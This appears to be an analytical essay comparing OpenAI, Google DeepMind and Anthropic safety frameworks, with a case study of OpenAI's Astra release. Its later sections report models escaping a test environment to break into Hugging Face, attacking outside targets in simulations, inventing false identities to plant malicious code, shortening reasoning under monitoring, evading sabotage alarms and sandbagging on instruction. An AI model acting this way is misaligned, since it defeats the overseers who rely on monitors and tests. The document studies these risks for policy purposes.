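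*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, noted that the company had not worked out its response to models that reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model did. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but no new version of the framework seems to have appeared by late November.

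The halt also ends when OpenAI meets a standard that it writes itself. The European Commission would have been in a similar position if it had certified its own support measures under the AI Act. Writing the standard down would not be enough, however, because another part of the framework requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes to a severe harm and defines a *Critical Capability Level* as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI research that could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. In April, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added *Tracked Capability Levels* for risks that are significant but less than severe and that may appear at a lower level of ability. So far these apply to weapons and to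 AI research and misalignment, but not to cyberattacks or manipulation. When a model reaches either kind of level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. For a Critical level, it must also support the assessment with a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

The lower level makes the policy less abrupt, because a model just short of a Critical level can still need some safeguards. But Google is less strict than OpenAI about internal use and development. It requires safeguards on use only for external release if people could misuse the model, but also for high-risk internal use if the model could automate AI research. In both cases, Google can keep developing the model if it judges the weights to be secure enough.

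Anthropic's policy covers four dangers: AI helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI helping well-funded teams invent new ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research. For each, a table lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, because it fears falling behind less careful rivals.

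In the industry column, a developer that reaches a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. For known weapons, for instance, this means arguing that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. For new weapons, the argument must also cover well-resourced attackers. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states.

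When a policy asks for a strong argument, the developer can use evidence and safeguards that nobody foresaw when writing the policy, but outsiders cannot easily show that an argument is too weak. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good argument looks like, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company's assessment is adequate. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outsiders can criticise. It must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits so much that readers cannot judge it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review at any time.

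METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a wider group of developers and identifies nine elements. These include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready, and a process for updating the policy. METR warns that each policy is still distinct, and the three designs differ on when to stop. OpenAI requires a halt at a stated level, while Google lists conditions under which it may continue. Anthropic commits to delaying its work only in certain competitive situations, though it keeps the right to pause in others.

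### What counts as automating AI research

The threshold for automated research is meant to detect AI improving AI, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed in either of two situations.

The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify. Allowing the higher cost gives some advance notice, since running a model of a given ability usually becomes cheaper over time. But the test is demanding, because models that could replace everyone except a few senior scientists would not meet it.

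The second situation is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use 3 times as much compute and improve their methods enough to get 3 times as much from each operation, for a 9-fold gain in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods). Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, and because the gains multiply, effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold that year.

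Doubling the pace of AI progress is harder than it sounds. If chip supplies still allowed only a 3-fold increase in compute, better methods would have to provide the other 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvements in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. Anthropic therefore warns against confusing a doubled pace with doubled researcher productivity, because its researchers might get twice as much done without making AI progress twice as fast.

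The faster pace must be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the change and that the trend would lead to further acceleration. Requiring only plausibility is sensible, because a company that hires people, buys chips and automates its research in the same year will struggle to separate the effects of each.

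Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since the policy of February 2026. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the first wording could be read to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, and the April version ruled out that reading. In July the company considered a case in which AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue.

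The reasoning fits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. However, if chips became plentiful again and the tools still doubled the pace, the yearly gain could jump to 81-fold with little warning. The wording lets Anthropic act on a pace it expects as well as one it observes, so it can respond early if it sees the jump coming. Both revisions excluded readings under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. The company explained them by the threshold's purpose, not by any new measurement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

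OpenAI's equivalent Critical threshold also has two parts. One is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The other is making gains like the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per gain as an example. If that pace held for three months, the company would have gone through three generations of models before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The first part is supposed to give earlier notice, but it depends on a judgement about research ability that no simple test can settle.

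### Warning thresholds and the time between tests

If a company waits until a model reaches a dangerous level to prepare safeguards, it will have to stop work or continue without them. One remedy is to set a warning threshold below the dangerous level. Google calls its version an *alert threshold* and intends it to show when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Reaching the alert threshold does not automatically require more safeguards, but Google then studies how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan. A Tracked Capability Level, by contrast, represents a real but smaller danger and can require its own safeguards.

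The gap between the warning and the danger has to be larger than the growth that can happen between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. Using the company's own example rates, the time that such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress:

| Yearly gain in effective compute | Gain in three months | Gain in six months | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
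|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 9.8 months |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 4.9 months |

At the ordinary pace of AI research, a company could safely test its models every six months. If that pace doubled, a model comfortably below the threshold at one test could be well above it by the next. A schedule based on how fast capabilities grow handles such a change better than one based on the calendar. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which would take 7.6 months at the ordinary pace and 3.8 months at double that pace. It also required one after six months of improvements made after the main training. Google allows itself to test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up, but does not specify how much faster progress would have to be.

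These calculations assume that someone can measure how close a model is to a dangerous capability. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict what a model six times larger could do, so it had relied on rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It dropped the numerical buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but a longer interval needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic no longer specified the buffer's size.

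A lower threshold can also serve as an early warning for a higher one. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only security controls, but the company wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research it would need at the Critical level. Anthropic used to have a comparable threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A new policy replaced the old structure two weeks later, and Anthropic's current table has no threshold for entry-level research. A separate trigger, based on a model's access and abilities, now determines when Anthropic must argue that the model won't commit sabotage. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured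 thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

### Stated conditions for relaxing safeguards

None of the nine elements METR identified is a condition for relaxing a safeguard. The three companies' policies include some ways to loosen requirements, but few of them depend on evidence that a danger is smaller than people feared.

Google's policy comes closest to a rule that can either loosen or tighten. If a model sets off an alert but proves to be far from the Critical level, and the risk remains acceptable, Google may reset the alert threshold. This would correct a premature warning, though a company that reset its thresholds after every alert could gradually lose its safety margin. When Google decides whether the safeguards on a release are sufficient, it also considers how often related harms have occurred and how severe they were, so a good record could justify lighter safeguards.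 The policy's description of that decision doesn't specify how long the record must be or how many people must have been looking for harm, although the biosafety cases showed that the strength of a clean record as evidence depends on both.

OpenAI reviews the list of dangers it tracks, and a danger must meet five criteria to stay on it: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In principle, evidence that a danger failed one of these criteria could lead OpenAI to stop tracking it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects. It explained that much of the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody outside government can fully study the risk. That is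 a reason to seek the government's help with testing, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. OpenAI kept its general restrictions on helping with weapons.

The framework's most detailed condition for lowering safeguards applies when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. By contrast, OpenAI sets no test for removing safeguards it activated as a precaution. If it learns that a safeguard is not working as expected, it must review whether the protection is sufficient, but it has no matching duty to review a safeguard that may be unnecessary. The *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly requires OpenAI to update its report on a model if something undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, but not if the model is as safe as before or safer.

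Under its plan for models that could help make known weapons, Anthropic can change the details of its ASL-3 protections but promises to keep "equally or more robust measures" over time. The industry-wide standard is more flexible, since a developer with good evidence could make a strong argument that fewer safeguards were enough. In practice, Anthropic has loosened its rules by rewriting the policy, often in the same revisions that tightened other parts.

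| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own lead to more tests, not automatically to ASL-3 | Looser | The ability was less dangerous at that level than it had assumed |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun its ability to assess risks |
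| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk was small |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review | Tighter | None in the change log |
| July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

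The first change in the table resembles the best biosafety revisions because Anthropic relaxed a requirement after concluding that it had overestimated a particular hazard. But the change log doesn't include the measurements behind that conclusion. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Anthropic's argument about insiders may be sound, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

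Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI may publish a material change to its *Frontier Governance Framework* up to 30 days after making it. Critics of either company can therefore read the reasons for loosening a rule, but may have no chance to dispute them before the change takes effect. By contrast, NIH's 1978 procedure gave the public at least 30 days' notice before its advisers met to discuss a proposal. The companies' policies also would not require anyone to reconsider a filter if a careful laboratory trial found that novices did no better with an unfiltered model than with the tools of 2021.

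## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds

Anthropic has run filters of this kind since 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The filters were part of its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated as a precaution. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but its policy required them unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold.

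### What Anthropic could not rule out

The worry was that Opus 4 might help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In a small trial described in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial didn't settle whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because a person who writes a better plan may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

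Under the older ASL-2 standard, Anthropic had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. For Opus 4 it added *classifiers*, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make these weapons. It also strengthened its security against sophisticated attackers without state backing. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and data could leave at 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them, giving staff time to notice.

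In 2026 Anthropic described the costs of these measures as "reasonable" but gave no figure. The best public indication comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which found that a research version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Biologists probably get more than their share of those refusals. Even so, the expected-loss test favours accepting these drawbacks when the alternative is a small chance of mass casualties.

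Anthropic could act on the day of release because it had prepared the safeguards in advance. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but the company started building them because it expected a later model would. Anthropic also assessed the new measures itself, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that they met the company's standard. The public version of the report leaves out details that might help an attacker.

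### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, Anthropic was still unsure how dangerous its models were in biology, and called its position a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

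A trial published the same month illustrates the difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, but the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it tested no models released in the six months before publication.

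A trial result can still be useful after a newer model comes out, so nobody would need to repeat the trial for every release. If the trial shows that the old model helps novices, a stronger successor probably helps them too. If it shows no benefit, the successor might still help them, but the result could justify lighter safeguards on the old model and on newer ones that are no more capable.

OpenAI faced the same ambiguity with Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives Astra's scores on four tests of whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

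| Biology test | OpenAI's warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above or below the warning level on the third test, depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. Training a model to refuse more requests makes it safer to release but harder to test, unless the testers use a version without that training. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but said laboratory studies with novices might eventually lead it to change that classification. This is one of the few times a company has named the kind of evidence that could lead it to lower a safeguard, though OpenAI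 did not say what result would be enough.

Ambiguity also made the thresholds less persuasive outside Anthropic. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince rival companies and governments to act too. Anthropic could adopt safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty turned out to be a weak argument for imposing them on everyone else. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

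### Astra from 7 August to 3 September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI was still tightening its security when it found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so in the following weeks it was responding to both the break-in and the finding about Astra.

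| Date | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's | The incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | The threshold |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise its safety framework | Both |
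| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under stricter requirements | Both |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient | The threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra | |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof. If it had waited until 1 September, Astra would have run under weaker controls for another 25 days. The stricter controls included isolated test environments, encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every task in which Astra could use tools.

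However, the incident did more than the threshold to stop training, and both Fortune (2026) and OpenAI attribute the two-week halt to it. OpenAI had already begun to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, was trained or tested with tools. The finding of 7 August extended that monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools and put work on Astra under the strictest security rules. A significant number of projects were still waiting to meet those rules on 18 August.

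OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical threshold until adequate safeguards exist. The company paused only the work that did not meet its new rules. It then announced in a single post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were adequate, so it never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately safeguarded. That is a reasonable way to handle a precautionary finding, but it means nobody has yet seen OpenAI carry out the full halt in its policy.

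OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new controls takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying in August that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

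The same article reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had kept its closest monitoring for the work it considered riskiest, so misjudging the model also removed the safeguard that might have revealed the mistake. This kind of failure matters for any rule based on thresholds. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune.

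No outside body had to approve any of these steps. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Other companies had no duty to follow. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Yet in July it had disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests.

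### Whether Astra had really crossed the threshold

A model can reach the Critical threshold by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tried a public test in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

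The company's security experts then gave Astra a real browser and a real operating system to attack, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

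Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges of Irregular's hardest kind, which involve real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. OpenAI's own experts had demonstrated attacks on two well-protected systems, while the threshold refers to "many". That wording would have let a company that wanted to avoid the label argue that Astra fell short. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which counts in its favour.

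### Did 27 days produce enough evidence?

Astra's safeguards had to prevent people from using the model for serious cyberattacks and prevent the model from taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on both risks.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
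| Tried to get round a safety check that had blocked it | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| A monitor caught deliberate failure on a test when the model had orders to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The case on misuse is fairly strong. OpenAI runs classifiers and account checks behind the model's own refusals, which fail 8.5% of the time. At that rate, refusals alone would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden cyber abilities without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. eWeek's *GPT-6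 Astra* notes that the standard release refuses to write even demonstration attacks, and that OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers.

The evidence about unauthorised actions is weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests where internet access had apparently been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented false identities to get malicious code into a shared software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and the Institute was still investigating whether Astra would behave the same way against real targets.

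That suspicion also makes the good results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had access to the model for three days. In 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, the model mentioned that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI can often check a model's motives by reading its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. This became less reliable with Astra. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote a much shorter one, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of those attacks. But in other tests, Astra sometimes followed instructions to sabotage OpenAI's simulated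 systems without setting off the most urgent alarm.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) replies that these failures come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These points support the reply, but it relies on the alignment tests to make up for weaker monitoring, and those tests are harder to trust when monitors reveal less about why the model behaved well.

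The comparison with Sol also doesn't account for how much harm each incident could cause. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags, but it is much better at hacking. If a typical incident involving Astra did a little more than twice as much damage, the total risk would be no lower than Sol's. At the simulated rate, a million coding tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI also warns that its monitor may miss misconduct or act too late to prevent damage.

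The work of those 27 days seems to have justified a release with limited cyber access, but not much confidence that Astra would stay within its instructions, partly because time was short. The AI Security Institute could not finish testing whether Astra evades monitoring in longer tasks, and said that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. Waiting a few more weeks would have delayed the benefits to ordinary users and to people who defend computer systems, but it would have given OpenAI an outside answer to the question on which its own evidence was weakest. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum period for outside testing, so the company could decide when it had learned enough.

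OpenAI revised the system card after the release. On 9 September it added that finding no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and removed a chart that had caused confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on health questions, which a faulty setup had distorted, and added results from updated alignment tests. In the updated tests, Sol tried to attack the planted target in 59.6% of runs, while Astra still never did. None of these changes undermines the decision to release. But the first version should have included the warning about how to read the alignment results, because customers and officials were then deciding how far to trust the model.

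*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI does not seem to have released its revised framework yet, but it has published two partial accounts of its new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, offers early guidelines for documenting why a training run is safe to continue. In it, the company said it was still working on a framework for such practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how OpenAI protects its models during research, internal use and release. Until the revised framework replaces the April 2025 version, OpenAI's next Critical model will come under rules that the company considers too narrow.

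### When models outgrow the tests

The tests behind these decisions quickly stop being useful. OpenAI has retired both tests it used for the High threshold in cybersecurity because models now score close to the maximum, and it may also retire two of the four biology tests. It also dropped a test of whether models can predict which proteins bind to each other. Each question had one right answer, which the model was not supposed to know, but a label in the test's software gave this away, and some early versions of the model noticed. OpenAI found it hard to say what score should cause concern on several of the replacement tests, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

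METR has a similar problem with its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

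At that pace, the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over nine months. To measure it, testers would have to write tasks of that length and pay skilled people to attempt them. Five attempts at one task would take 800 hours. The horizon would also more than triple in the six months that can pass between two of Anthropic's risk reports. A threshold that depends on such tests therefore needs either a much larger safety margin or a new source of evidence.

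For automated research, the evidence will probably have to come from the companies themselves. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Anthropic's threshold concerns systems that could double the pace of AI progress, and these tasks are too easy to distinguish such a system from a very good assistant. OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached its High threshold for self-improvement partly because the model solved only 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. To check either company's judgement, an outsider would need its records of what its researchers did, how long the work took and how much of it AI did.

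In October 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That argument weakens as models become more capable. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

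METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the assessment always clears safe models. If the assessment would catch every dangerous model, a clean result lowers that chance to zero. If it would catch half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it would catch one in ten, to about 9%. A company that reports a low risk should therefore also report how often its methods detect dangers planted to test them.

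*Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, could make low scores harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. It did not report that Astra had sandbagged without being told to in the tests for dangerous abilities. But a low score now depends on the model's cooperation as well as on the quality of the test. Companies can apply safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. They will then need evidence other than a low score to justify removing those safeguards.

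## When policies are loosened because of competitors

A company can also weaken its safeguards because its rivals don't have them, even without new evidence about the danger. By contrast, NIH exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12 after studies suggested that the strain was safer than people had feared. A company that cites competition accepts that its model may be as dangerous as ever, but argues that the rule's drawbacks are now too great or its benefits too small.

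Both complaints can be justified. In the expected-loss test, a rule costs more when customers leave for a less restricted model, and it prevents less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an industry has two equally capable firms, and safeguards cost each of them 3 a year.

| Firms with safeguards | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 6 | 7 |
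| One | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If one firm drops its safeguards, the other firm's safeguards prevent only 1 unit of harm at a cost of 3. The second firm could then reasonably drop its own safeguards, even if it cared about the public as much as about itself. Expected harm would be ten times its starting level, although nobody had learned anything new about the models.

### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2026

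Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable, but the policy always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent the catastrophe.

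METR suggested a broader exception that year, but with demanding conditions (quoted in Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A company could continue if it thought other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

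A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a broader exception, which no longer required a rival to be on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without measures "equivalent" to Anthropic's. In that case, Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

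Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, removed the implied commitment to pause. It also changed protection against theft by most state-backed attackers from a future requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did.

| Policy | Starting point | What would change it |
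|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Strict safeguards or a pause | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| October 2024 | Strict safeguards or a pause | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Existing safeguards and non-binding goals | Clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals are careful |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were lax, but now begins with more modest ones, which it will strengthen if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead.

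The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. In that situation, the 2024 policy kept the strict safeguards in place, while the 2026 policy keeps the modest ones, because it requires Anthropic to delay its work only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors.

Anthropic promises such a delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or merely secretive, which is when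 a company would feel the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not require it to.

### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI had adopted its own exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first do four things:

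- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI kept the strict starting point that Anthropic later gave up, and it does not seem to have used the exception so far. The exception's conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It would also have to compare its safeguards with a rival's, knowing only what the rival publishes and what testers can learn from outside.

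### How two exceptions can loosen each other

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each block 99% of dangerous requests, and both have policies that let them loosen their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. A third company releases an equally capable model that blocks only 80%. Alder lowers its own rate to 95%, which saves computing power and blocks fewer legitimate requests from biologists. Birch now has two rivals with weaker safeguards, so it lowers its rate to 90%. Alder then has two rivals with weaker safeguards as well, and drops to 85%.

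Dangerous requests are now fifteen times as likely to get past Alder's safeguards as they were at the start. If the third company then fixes its model, neither exception requires Alder or Birch to return to its old rate. Nobody has remeasured the danger at any point.

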